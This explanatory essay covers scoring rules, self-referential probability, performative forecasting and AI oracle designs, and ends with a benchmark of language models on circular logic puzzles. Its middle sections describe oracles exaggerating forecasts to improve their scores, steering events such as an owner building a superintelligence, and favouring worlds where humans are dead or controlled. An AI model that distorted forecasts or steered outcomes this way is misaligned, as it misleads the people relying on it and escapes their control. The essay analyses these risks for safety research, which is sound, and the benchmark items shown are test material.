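Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 to check weather forecasts. If the oracle reports a probability r that a statement is true, its loss is (1 − r)² if the statement is true and r² if it is false. Under the logarithmic score, the loss is −ln r if the statement is true and −ln(1 − r) if it is false. Large language models learn to predict text by minimizing the logarithmic loss.

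Suppose the oracle believes that a statement has probability q. Its expected Brier loss for reporting r is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only if the report matches the belief. The second term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, from 0 if the outcome is certain to 0.25 if q is one half. An oracle that forecasts tomorrow's rain can't change the second term, so it does best to report q. If q is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for the honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0.3 for a report of 1. The logarithmic score also favours honesty, because the slope of its expected loss is zero only where q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r), which means r = q.

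If the report affects the outcome, q changes with r. The oracle can then also reduce its loss by making the outcome more predictable.

### One statement about its own report

The statement "The oracle gives this statement a probability below t" is true if the oracle prints a probability r below t, and false otherwise. The squared-error loss is therefore (1 − r)² when r < t and r² when r ≥ t.

| t | Loss just below t (statement true) | Loss at t (statement false) | Best report |
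|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | just over 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | just over 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | just over 0.09 | 0.49 | none |

The first row is the 30% statement from the first section. The best report makes the statement false, since a lower report would make it true and miss by more than 0.7. At t = 0.7, a report of 0.69 loses 0.0961 and a report of 0.699 loses 0.0906. Reports closer to 0.7 from below bring the loss closer to 0.09, but no report reaches it. An oracle limited to whole percentages has a best report, 69%. The logarithmic score gives the same results.

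The reflective ℙ also assigns 0.3 to the first of these statements, and on the daily version Garrabrant and colleagues' prices tend to 0.3. Both numbers represent uncertainty, but the oracle that minimizes its Brier loss has no doubt when it reports 30%, so a reader who takes the report to mean "three chances in ten" is mistaken. A reader who knows the exact wording can work out from the report that the statement is false.

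The related statement "The oracle gives this statement probability 0" has no best report under either score. If the oracle prints 0, the statement is true and the Brier loss is 1. If it prints 0.01, the statement is false and the loss is 0.0001, and every smaller positive number does better still. Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* derives a contradiction from a similar sentence, one equivalent to "The rational probability for this sentence is 0". One of the assumptions is that a rational thinker gives probability 0 to any claim of the form "A, and the rational probability for A is 0". If A is the sentence itself, both halves of this claim are equivalent, so the sentence has rational probability 0. But this proves the sentence, and a proven sentence should not have probability 0. No such contradiction arises for an oracle that prints a number.

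### Caie's argument for incoherent probabilities

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended the rule that probabilities should be coherent by showing that, for any incoherent set, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. For example, suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 to rain and 1 to no rain. The total Brier loss on the two statements is 1.25 if it rains and 0.25 if it doesn't. Changing the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75 reduces the loss to 1.125 if it rains and 0.125 if it doesn't.

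The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that this defence fails for statements about one's own probabilities. Let π be the statement above with t = 0.5, and suppose the oracle reports probabilities for both π and "not π".

| Report for π | Report for "not π" | π is then | Total Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | true | 1.125 |

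The numbers in the first row add up to 1.5, so they are incoherent. The change that reduced the loss in the rain example increases it here, because a report of 0.25 makes π true. No pair of reports loses less than 0.25, since the report for π alone always loses at least that much. The best coherent pair, in the second row, loses another 0.25 because "not π" is true and is assigned only 0.5.

Caie's principle is that one should judge a set of probabilities only by its accuracy in the situation that would result from having it. By that standard, the most accurate probabilities are sometimes incoherent.

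### Replies to Caie

In a 2015 reply, Campbell-Moore showed that anyone who accepts Caie's principle has to accept much more than probabilities that don't add up:

- Equivalent statements can get different probabilities. The best reports for π and for "π and π" are 0.5 and 0, because π is false and only the first report affects that.
- The best report can express doubt about itself. If we change "below 0.5" to "0.5 or below", the best report is 0.5 and the statement is true. The oracle then gives only 50% to a plain description of what it has just reported.
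- Negative numbers can win. For "The number the oracle gives this statement is above −0.25 and below 0.5", a report of −0.25 makes the statement false and loses only 0.0625, whereas every report from 0 to 1 loses at least 0.25.
- Different proper scoring rules can recommend different reports. Take "This statement gets at most 0.5, or it gets at most 0.6 and its negation gets at least 0.2". The best reports under the Brier score are 0.6 and 0.2, with a loss of 0.20. The logarithmic score prefers 0.5 and 0, with a loss of 0.69 against 0.73.

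The second point weakens Caie's case most, because he also argues for incoherence on the grounds that coherent people cannot always know their own probabilities. Schechter notes that this argument requires a thinker who can perfectly distinguish probabilities above one half from those below it.

An oracle's designers could avoid some of these results by rejecting numbers outside the range from 0 to 1 and by computing the report for "not π" as 1 minus the report for π. They would still have to choose a scoring rule, and Caie's principle gives no reason to choose one proper rule over another.

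Carr (2017), in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, agrees with Caie that coherence and the pursuit of accuracy can conflict, but keeps coherence. Her main example is a variant of the yoga student's handstand. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can. If your confidence is r, your expected Brier loss is r(1 − r), which is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at one half. Pursuing accuracy therefore means becoming certain of either success or failure. Carr thinks this is wrong, because the teacher's information is symmetrical between the two. You might also have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that you are the kind of person who stays unsure in such situations. She adds that it would be odd if the evidence could support full confidence either way but nothing in between.

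Carr's preferred rules ignore the effect that a belief has on the facts, and she admits that this is hard to justify. The rules compare sets of probabilities even in situations where nobody has them, so they seem to evaluate mathematical functions instead of anyone's beliefs. In *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, Mahtani discusses a similar choice about calibration. Nobody can be calibrated about statements like π. Suppose Annie considers a large set of these statements about her own probabilities. If she gives each one 0.4, they are all true, and if she gives each one 0.6, they are all false. Mahtani suggests asking whether Annie's probabilities could be calibrated if they belonged to someone else. Caie replied that he couldn't see why this would matter unless calibration is a goal.

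Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment about such statements, which for an oracle would mean silence.

This dispute is about what people ought to believe, but a trained oracle will tend towards whatever its score rewards. Its designers therefore need to know how far the best-scoring reports are from honest ones. This matters for ordinary forecasts too, because readers may act on them.

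### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a reaction function f to describe the effect of a forecast. If the oracle reports p, it believes that the event will then happen with probability f(p). A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p. In one example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 30% leads to a probability of 24.6%, so it is not a fixed point. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, and choosing among them is a separate problem.

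A continuous f always has a fixed point, because f(p) is at least p when p = 0 and at most p when p = 1, so the two must be equal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem gives the same result for more than two outcomes. The argument doesn't apply to the 30% statement because its f jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.3. A continuous f has only one fixed point if it always changes by less than the report does, since between two fixed points both would change by the same amount.

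One might expect the oracle to report the fixed point when there is only one. Suppose a crowdfunding campaign's chance of success is 60% plus a quarter of the probability the oracle announces. The only fixed point is 80%.

| Report | Chance of success | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 82.5% | 0.15 |
| 95% | 83.75% | 0.14875 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.15 |

The report that scores best is 95%, which is more than 11 percentage points too high. Exaggerating makes the oracle somewhat less accurate, but it also makes success more likely and the outcome more predictable. Under the logarithmic score, the best report is about 87%, and the true chance is then about 82%.

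Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest report is best when the report has no effect on the outcome. The argument for two outcomes is as follows.

1. For each possible report, the expected score is a straight line when plotted against the true probability. An honest forecaster always has the best of these lines, so the honest score G(p) is their upper edge. It curves upwards and cannot have its highest point strictly between 0 and 1.
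2. Choose any fixed point p* between 0 and 1. There is then some other probability p′ with G(p′) > G(p*).
3. Let the reaction function be f(p) = p + ε(p* − p) for a small ε. It pulls every report slightly towards p*, which is its only fixed point.
4. If the oracle reports p′, the true probability is almost p′, so the expected score is almost G(p′). For small enough ε, this is higher than the score for p*.

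This kind of mismatch is typical. Let g be the slope of G and g′ the slope of g. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero shows that any best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p),

where f′ is the slope of the reaction function. The left side is the error in the report. For the error to be zero, either f′ or g has to be exactly zero at the fixed point, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that for smooth reaction functions drawn at random this almost never happens. With the Brier score, the right side is f′(p) × (p − ½), so the error is at most half the slope of the reaction function.

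They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes. They drew 1,000 linear reaction functions at random and found the report with the best Brier score for the 948 where the calculation finished in time. On average, the best report was 0.100 away from the true probabilities, which is the distance produced by shifting about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The middle half of these distances lay between 0.042 and 0.138. The distance tended to be larger when reports had more influence, but the position of the fixed point mattered more.

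### A repair that works for two outcomes

The formula for the error implies that designers can reduce it by choosing a scoring rule where g is small compared with g′. If g(p) = e^(kp), the ratio g/g′ is 1/k everywhere. The oracle then scores e^(kp)(1 + 1/k − p) if the event happens and e^(kp)(1/k − p) if it doesn't, where higher scores are better. This rule is proper, and its error is at most the slope of f divided by k. With k = 10, the best report in the crowdfunding example is 83.3%, and the true chance is then 80.8%. If the designers know a limit on how steep f can be, they can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough k.

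The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. A misreport of a given size lowers the expected score e^(k/6) times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, a factor of about 5 for k = 10. Keeping the crowdfunding error within a tenth of a percentage point requires k = 250, which makes the factor about a billion billion. An AI system trained with such a score would learn almost nothing about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves this accuracy has exponentially uneven stakes. This rule also gives the oracle a reason to prefer that the event happens, because an honest report of a higher probability scores better.

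No such repair exists for questions with three or more outcomes, such as which company's shares will do best next week. For any limit on the slope of f, there is a minimum error that every proper scoring rule leaves in at least one case, and for small slopes that minimum is at least proportional to the slope. Splitting the question into a yes-or-no question about each company doesn't help if the reports have to add up to 100%, because the sum of the separate scores is a proper scoring rule for the whole list.

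### Aiming for stable reports

All these results assume that the oracle looks for the report with the best expected score, counting the report's own effects. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a report performatively optimal, a term from machine-learning research on predictions that influence their own data. The alternative is a performatively stable report, which is a report p that is the best response to f(p), the probability that results after the world reacts to p, when f(p) is held fixed. With a strictly proper score, the best report for f(p) is f(p) itself, so the stable reports are exactly the fixed points, where f(p) = p.

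One can look for a stable report by repeatedly replacing the current report with the best one for the situation it produced. In the crowdfunding example, starting from 0, the reports are 60%, 75%, 78.75% and 79.7%, approaching 80%. On the 30% statement, the reports alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Campbell-Moore's response to Caie gives the same pattern. In it, a person holds fixed the truth value that their current probabilities produce and asks which probabilities are closest to it. For π, no single number is a stable answer, and each revision makes another one necessary, as in the revision theory of truth.

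Carr objects to treating stability as a sign that a report is justified. Suppose the true chance will be 0.5 above or below whatever probability you adopt, unless you adopt 0.79, in which case it will be 0.79. Carr denies that this is evidence for 0.79. That seems right, but readers of a published forecast need a number that is accurate once they have seen it, and only 0.79 is.

Markets can also produce forecasts close to a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this happens when each trader has little influence on the market's forecast. Such a trader gains almost nothing by trying to change the outcome and has to profit from accuracy.

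### Training an oracle by its score

Whether training leads towards optimal or stable reports depends on what the training method treats as fixed. Suppose the oracle answers a question, and the designers record the outcome and adjust the oracle slightly, so that its next report on such questions moves towards 1 if the event happened and towards 0 if it didn't. The adjustment takes the outcome as given, so it doesn't reward the oracle for influencing the outcome. Under this method, reports on the crowdfunding question settle around 80%.

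On the 30% statement, the reports settle around 0.3, although there is no fixed point. A report below 0.3 makes the statement true and moves the next report up, while a report of 0.3 or more makes it false and moves the next report down. If each adjustment covers a small fixed fraction of the distance to 0 or 1, upward and downward steps near 0.3 have lengths in a ratio of about 7 to 3. The steps balance when three in ten go up, so the statement is true about 30% of the time. The reports are therefore accurate as a long-run frequency, as with a logical inductor's prices, though no individual report matches the statement's truth value.

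The result is different if the designers let several versions of the oracle answer live questions and keep the one with the lowest average loss. A version that announces 95% for every campaign like the one above will tend to beat a version that announces 80%. The same incentive appears if an oracle learns by trial and error which reports earn good scores. Designers who train with fixed outcomes can still reintroduce it if they choose which model to release by its record on live forecasts.

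None of this helps with the liar question, which has no outcome for the grader to score.

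## Questions with several correct answers, and answers given as ranges

In the last section's bank-run example, a newspaper could print a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, and its readers' withdrawals would then make that number accurate. This is the forecasting counterpart of the truth-teller question, but it is easier to score because a grader can wait to see whether the bank run happens. The score doesn't settle which number to print, though. An accurate forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so an oracle choosing by score would be indifferent between a forecast that leads to the bank probably surviving and one that leads to it probably failing.

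### How an accurate forecast can steer events

Stuart Armstrong describes a similar choice in a forum post, *Predicting perverse donors*. The owner of a million-dollar company that earns $100,000 a year asks an AI system to predict next year's profit.

- If the system predicts zero, the owner concludes that it has foreseen some disaster and closes the company. The profit is zero.
- If it predicts ten million dollars, the owner looks for a project that could possibly earn so much, finds a risky gamble, and cancels everything else to fund it. The gamble pays off, and the profit is ten million.

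Both forecasts are exactly right, so both get a perfect score. The system can only print a number, but which number it prints determines whether the company survives. The owner cannot learn from either forecast what the company would have earned without one.

Armstrong expects most forecasts to stay close to what would have happened anyway, because most plans don't depend much on forecasts. He worries about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. His most extreme example is a predicted profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Its digits, split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and converted to letters of the alphabet, spell SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then delivers that profit. The system could make this forecast without aiming for that outcome, as long as it worked out that the number would come true. A simple predictor probably couldn't do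 that, but Armstrong fears that a system could gradually learn how people react to its forecasts.

Rubi and Johannes use the stock market as an example in a forum post on how to train oracles. If people trust an oracle, a forecast of rising prices makes them buy and a forecast of falling prices makes them sell. An oracle that accounts for these effects might favour whichever forecast leads to the most predictable world, and the most predictable worlds may be ones where humans are dead or under an AI system's control. The oracle's designers could ask it to pick the forecast that is best for humanity, but then they would have to give it the right goals, which is the problem they hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

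### A forecast that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke remove the choice by changing the question. Their counterfactual oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. The design works as follows:

1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a share price in three months.
2. With a small probability, a random event called an erasure hides o from everyone. An automated system then waits for the value of F and scores o with a proper scoring rule.
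3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read o.

The oracle is scored only when its answer o is erased, so its best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. Nobody reads o in that case, so o can't change F, and there is only one best answer. The company owner would learn what profit to expect if the system had given no answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. After an erasure, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read the forecast, a company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6, the ideal counterfactual forecast is 6, and the company then earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only forecast for this company that would be accurate after publication is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5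 = 10.5. In training, the network's error fell to zero on erasures but not on the forecasts people read, where profits are 30% higher than the counterfactual figure.

In other cases, the counterfactual forecast is clearly better. The donor in the title of Armstrong's post has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000, but first asks the charity to predict the donation. The donor will then replace the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, which leaves the charity with nothing. A counterfactual oracle would predict £1,000,000, and the charity would receive £999,999.

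Readers may even want a forecast to turn out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want to prevent what it predicts. The paper describes a counterfactual oracle whose answers are erased only in a "planning world", the model in which the system works out its best answer, and never in reality.

Real erasures work only if people then go without an answer. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer has to account for people reading the second's. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again. Rubi and Johannes doubt that people who want an answer would comply, and a rephrased question causes the same problem. They also imagine two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people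 will read the other's. If both give the same forecast, it has to be one that comes true when people read it, so the problem of having several such forecasts returns.

### Leaving the choice to a rule

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle describes a world that the asker is not in. The oracle's answer assumes that nobody reads it, and the asker already knows that this will be false. In Heitzig's startup example, the company has a 40% chance of success if the oracle says nothing, but only about 31% if the oracle announces 40%, so the founder has learned a number that no longer applies to her. The objection has less force for a flood warning, where residents want to know what will happen if they do nothing. Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's freedom to choose but not the influence of its answers, since people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them.

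Bengio and colleagues also want a forecast to remain accurate after its release, and they divide the work between two components. One of them, the Predictor, answers conditional questions, such as "If the system releases a forecast of 90%, how likely is success?" Each conditional question has one answer given the data, so the Predictor never has to choose among fixed points.

A separate program, the Scaffold, makes that choice by explicit rules. One acceptable rule is to prefer the fixed point with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If no fixed point exists, the Scaffold can release the number that comes closest to being a fixed point. For the 30% statement, that number is again 30%. The forecasts still influence events, but they are now chosen by rules that people can audit and dispute instead of by a trained network.

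The Predictor might still steer events by favouring some outcomes. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and its chance of going up equals the released forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the number to 50 by forecasting 3/4 whenever it is below 50 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

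Their condition of consequence-invariance is meant to prevent this. It requires a predictor to treat futures alike if they are mirror images under its prior beliefs. A predictor that leans upwards at −20 must lean downwards equally at 20. Steering to 50 means leaning upwards at both, so the condition rules out steering to 50 but, as they acknowledge, permits steering towards 0. They prove that the ideal Predictor satisfies the condition, but a trained one may violate it through ordinary errors, so they impose it on the training process instead.

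### Sentences whose probability is a range

An oracle could also give a range instead of choosing one answer. Campbell-Moore's 2015 semantics extends Kripke's theory of truth to probability, and it gives some sentences a range of probabilities rather than a single value.

The construction starts from several possible worlds. Each world settles the ordinary facts and has its own weights, which add up to 1 and represent how likely a person in that world thinks each of the worlds is. Sentences about truth and probability start without a value and gain one in stages, as in Kripke's theory, but in all the worlds at once. "S has a probability of at least r" becomes true in a world once the worlds where S is true have a total weight of at least r. It becomes false once the worlds where S is false have a total weight above 1 − r, because the probability of S can then no longer reach r.

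Suppose three worlds have a weight of 1/3 each, and S is true in the first, false in the second and still without a value in the third. The probability of S is then at least 0.3 and less than 0.7. The claim that it is at least 0.5 depends on the third world, so that claim has no value yet. If S never gets a value in the third world, its probability remains a range from 1/3 to 2/3.

The 30% statement and its truth-teller counterpart, "You give this statement a probability above 30%", get no value in any world at the least fixed point, so each has a range of 0 to 1. The range is more useful when a question mixes such a statement with ordinary facts. If the reactor has a 90% chance of being safe, "The reactor is safe and the 30% statement is true" has a range of 0 to 0.9, and "The reactor is safe or the 30% statement is true" has a range of 0.9 to 1.

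The semantics avoids one defect of the reflective ℙ, which can assign probability 1 to the claim that some number has a property while assigning probability 0 to each particular number having it. Campbell-Moore shows that the semantics satisfies a suitable version of Gaifman's condition if the weights behave well for infinite collections of worlds. But the semantics no longer gives "the liar or its negation" probability 1. Campbell-Moore also develops a variant based on supervaluation, which is close to representing a person's beliefs as a set of ordinary probability functions instead of a single one. Each of these functions gives "the liar or its negation" probability 1.

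An oracle that had to report both ends of the range would have exactly one correct answer to each question, once its designers had chosen the worlds and weights. But the language includes Kripke's truth predicate, so the ends are at least as hard to compute as his least fixed point. The worlds also fix all ordinary facts in advance, including whether a startup succeeds, so the semantics doesn't cover forecasts that change those facts.

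### The smallest self-consistent set

Heitzig's proposal is designed for forecasts of that kind. The oracle announces a set C of probabilities, called a credal set, instead of a single number. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle announces C. The baseline f(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, is the event's probability if the oracle declines to answer.

If the only requirement is that f(C) belong to C, the set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always qualifies. In the startup example, {0.1} also qualifies, because announcing 10% makes 10% accurate, and so does {0.9}. No smallest set qualifies there, since it would have to lie inside both {0.1} and {0.9} and would therefore be empty, and f(∅) can't belong to the empty set.

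Heitzig's requirement is stricter. A reader who sees C may narrow it down to some part C′ and act as though the oracle had announced C′. A set is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where C′ ⊆ C means that C′ is a part of C, possibly all of it or nothing. So whichever part of the answer a reader adopts, the resulting probability is still in the answer, and the answer contains no number that couldn't come about in this way.

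Several sets may be strongly self-consistent, and the oracle reports the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest one exists, provided that enlarging C never shrinks F(C), the right-hand side of the equation. This condition holds because a larger set keeps all the parts of the smaller one.

1. Call C sealed if F(C) ⊆ C, meaning that no reading of C leads outside it. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 is sealed. Let M contain the numbers that belong to every sealed set.
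2. M lies inside every sealed set C, so F(M) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since F(M) lies inside every sealed set, it lies inside M, and M is sealed.
3. From F(M) ⊆ M it follows that F(F(M)) ⊆ F(M), so F(M) is sealed too. M lies inside every sealed set, so M ⊆ F(M).
4. Hence F(M) = M. Every strongly self-consistent set is sealed, so M lies inside all of them.

Kripke's least fixed point exists for the same reason. The theorem doesn't require f to be continuous, so it still applies when people's reactions jump suddenly. M always contains the baseline, so it is never empty. If the announcement has no effect on the event, M contains only the event's ordinary probability.

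### The founder's answer

In the startup example, 10%, 80% and 90% each come true if announced. Any other number below 80% leads to a chance of success that is closer to 10%, and any other number above 80% to one closer to 90%. A spread of numbers unsettles people and pulls the chance towards the baseline of 40%. Heitzig gives f an exact formula, so one can build up the smallest set from nothing:

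| Step | Set so far | Where the new numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | The oracle declines to answer |
| 2 | 0.31, 0.40 | It announces 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40 | It announces 0.31, or 0.31 and 0.40 together |

Continuing in this way produces a solid band from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points between there and 0.40. The set contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because no part of it leads to a chance above 40%. Heitzig also defines an even-handed variant, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every individual number that would come true if announced. In this case it runs from 0.10 to 0.90. This variant treats the pessimistic and optimistic outcomes alike but gives the founder little information, and announcing it would give her a chance of about 41%. Heitzig leaves open which of the two better defines a canonical answer.

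A band with scattered points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. Let g(p) be the reaction to a single number p, and let a be the baseline. The theorem on intervals has two conditions:

- g is continuous, and it never falls when p rises.
- The reaction to an interval lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the single numbers in it.

The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from a to p*, the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)), …. This p* is a performatively stable forecast. To see why the theorem holds, suppose that g(a) is below a. The interval must contain a, so it must also contain g(a), then g(g(a)), and so on down to p*. It can stop there because every number from p* to a, and every interval of such numbers, has a reaction between p* and g(a).

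The startup example violates the condition on intervals, because a spread of numbers moves the chance towards 40%. But the chance still stays between 0.10 and 0.40, so the smallest interval is still [0.10, 0.40].

The result depends heavily on the baseline. In a version of the startup that met both conditions, a baseline of 0.79 would give the interval [0.10, 0.79], and a baseline of 0.81 would give [0.81, 0.90]. Heitzig defends leaving out the other equilibria on the grounds that a person who starts from the baseline and keeps updating would never reach them. But a small error in the oracle's estimate of the baseline could then change a mostly pessimistic answer to an optimistic one. People can't fully check the estimates against outcomes, because they see the reaction only to the answer that the oracle actually gives. Heitzig lists estimating f for all the other answers as an open problem.

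Proper scoring rules don't work well for sets, so Heitzig would not score the announced set. A neural network would predict f(C) for hypothetical announcements, and training would score these predictions against what actually happened. An ordinary search would then compute the smallest set. If the search rounds the ends of its intervals outwards to a grid, such as whole percentages, it finishes in a limited number of steps. The rounded interval may be wider than the exact one but always contains it. Heitzig suggests this procedure as a rule for the Scaffold of Bengio and colleagues, although it releases a single number.

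### When no single number would come true

Heitzig doesn't apply the rule to a liar-like question, where giving any single number as the answer would make that answer wrong. The calculation below applies it to one, a variant of the earlier example of Alice and her insecure boss. The boss reads the oracle's forecast of her promotion and promotes her if every number in it is below 1/2, but not otherwise. If the oracle declines to answer, he tosses a coin, so the baseline is 1/2.

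| Step | Set so far | Where the new number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | The boss tosses a coin |
| 2 | 0, 1/2 | The oracle announces 1/2, and he doesn't promote her |
| 3 | 0, 1/2, 1 | The oracle announces 0, and he promotes her |

The process ends there, because the boss's reaction always makes the chance 0, 1/2 or 1. The set {0, 1/2, 1} is the only self-consistent one, since any such set must contain 1/2, and therefore 0, and therefore 1. If the answer has to be an interval, it grows from 1/2 to [0, 1/2] and then to [0, 1].

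So the question has exactly one correct answer, but that answer allows every probability and by itself gives Alice no information about her prospects. Announcing it also ensures that the boss won't promote her, because it contains numbers of 1/2 or more, and anyone who knows his rule can work this out. The answer has one advantage over the 0.5 that a reflective ℙ or a logical inductor's prices would suggest, because Alice can't mistake it for a forecast of a fair coin toss.

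## How language models judge self-referential statements

People already question language models much as they would an oracle, and developers use language models to grade other models' answers. It therefore matters whether a model can distinguish between liar questions, truth-teller questions, and questions that only look paradoxical.

*I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of harmless self-reference. Models had to complete statements such as "The penultimate word in this sentence is" (a correct completion is "is") and judge whether finished statements were true. All the models scored close to chance, though larger ones did somewhat better. They also scored close to chance on similar statements about other sentences, so they had trouble with statements about language in general, not specifically with self-reference.

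### A circle with one solution

Ji Ho Bae's *Phantom Paradoxes* reports an October 2026 test of whether models wrongly find contradictions in circular statements that can be given consistent truth values. Each prompt lists a few statements about one another's truth and asks about one of them. The model must use ordinary two-valued logic and end its answer with one of four labels. TRUE and FALSE mean that the statement has that value in every consistent assignment of truth values. UNDERDETERMINED means that its value differs between consistent assignments, as with a truth-teller. INCONSISTENT means that no consistent assignment exists, as with the liar.

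One of Bae's items has four statements, and the question is whether D is true.

- **A:** B is true.
- **B:** Either A is true or C is false, but not both.
- **C:** B is false and D is true.
- **D:** C is true or A is true, or both.

By the first statement, A and B have the same value. If C were false, B would be true exactly when A was false, so A and B would differ. Therefore C is true, which makes B false and D true. A is then also false, and all four statements are consistent with these values. The correct label is TRUE.

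The revision process reaches this solution within four revisions from any of the sixteen possible starting guesses. Kripke's process doesn't reach it, because each statement depends on another that has no value yet, so all four stay undefined.

Bae built 144 such systems of four to six statements, 36 for each label. The main analysis uses 56 that have exactly one consistent assignment, so INCONSISTENT is always the wrong answer. Each is worded in two ways, one about true and false statements and one about registers that are on or off.

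To find out what causes the errors, Bae compared these systems with three kinds of control:

- A *grounded twin* replaces enough references with constants to break the circle, using the values from the solution. In the example, A becomes "FALSE", C becomes "TRUE and TRUE", and D becomes "C is true or FALSE". The answer is the same, but Kripke's process now reaches it in two rounds.
- A *constraint twin* has the same solution but no statements about truth. The example becomes a list of 14 conditions on four bits, such as "at least one of these holds: A is 0, C is 0, D is 1".
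- A *likelihood-matched control* is a version of the grounded twin, sometimes with different names for the statements, whose text the model finds about as likely as the circular text. This tests whether models simply do worse on unusual text.

### How often models saw a contradiction

Bae found that, averaged over four open models, INCONSISTENT was more common on circular systems than on grounded twins (by 31.0 percentage points), constraint twins (36.4 points) and likelihood-matched controls (37.1 points). Bae chose the main tests after a small pilot had suggested this effect, but before collecting the responses. The percentages below are calculated from Bae's counts for the 56 systems.

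| Model | INCONSISTENT: circular | grounded twin | constraint twin | Correct: circular | grounded twin | constraint twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% | 30% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% | 72% | 18% |

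Models got 18% of the constraint twins right, against 32% of the circular systems, but their most common error on the twins was UNDERDETERMINED. So difficulty alone doesn't make a model report a contradiction. The word "true" isn't responsible either, since the gap between circular systems and grounded twins was similar with statements (29.9 points) and with registers (32.1).

The likelihood-matched control is weaker evidence than its result suggests, because in 159 of 171 cases the closest match was the ordinary grounded twin. Still, the rarity of the circular text is an unlikely explanation, since every model assigned it a higher likelihood per token than the grounded text. The gap for Llama-3.2-11B could be due to chance, and that model often called even the grounded twins inconsistent.

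### Ungrounded, not paradoxical

In Kripke's terms, the errors track whether a statement is ungrounded, not whether it is paradoxical. Models answered INCONSISTENT 41% of the time on the other 52 solvable circular systems, most of which are similar to truth-tellers. This was almost as often as on the 56 systems with one solution. For fifteen of those 56, including the example above, repeated revision settles on the solution from any starting guess. Models called these inconsistent only slightly less often than the other 41 systems (43% against 55% for Llama-3.3-70B), though Bae made this comparison after seeing the results.

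A separate set of 64 English sentences gives weaker support. Some of them are ungrounded but have only one consistent truth value. For example, a sentence that claims to be both true and false must be false, because if it were true it would also be false, while calling it false creates no contradiction. Models called such sentences inconsistent 23.4 points more often than grounded self-referential sentences with the same truth value. However, the gap was 37.5 points for false sentences and only 9.4 for true ones, and the gap for true sentences came from a single model. The false ungrounded sentences have contradictory content, and models may simply have reacted to that.

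### Looking for the answer inside the model

Bae also examined the models' internal states at the end of each question, before they had written anything. For each layer of a model, Bae subtracted the average state on 64 false arithmetic statements from the average state on 64 true ones. States further along the resulting "truth direction" look more like those for true statements. Bae used only layers where the state for a true arithmetic statement lay further along this direction than the state for a false one at least 90% of the time, tested on statements not used to compute the direction.

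On grounded twins, the best layer's direction ranked an item whose answer was TRUE above one whose answer was FALSE 69% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. The figure was no better than chance on circular systems, at 44% to 51%, and close to chance on constraint twins, at 52% to 60%. Bae concludes that a model falsely reports a contradiction only when it has not settled the value and the statements depend on one another's truth in a circle.

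The measurement could miss a value that the model represents in some other way. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) compares how one open model internally represents falsehoods and impossible statements, including self-referential paradoxes. As its title indicates, the model represents the two differently, so a direction fitted to true and false sums may not detect a paradox.

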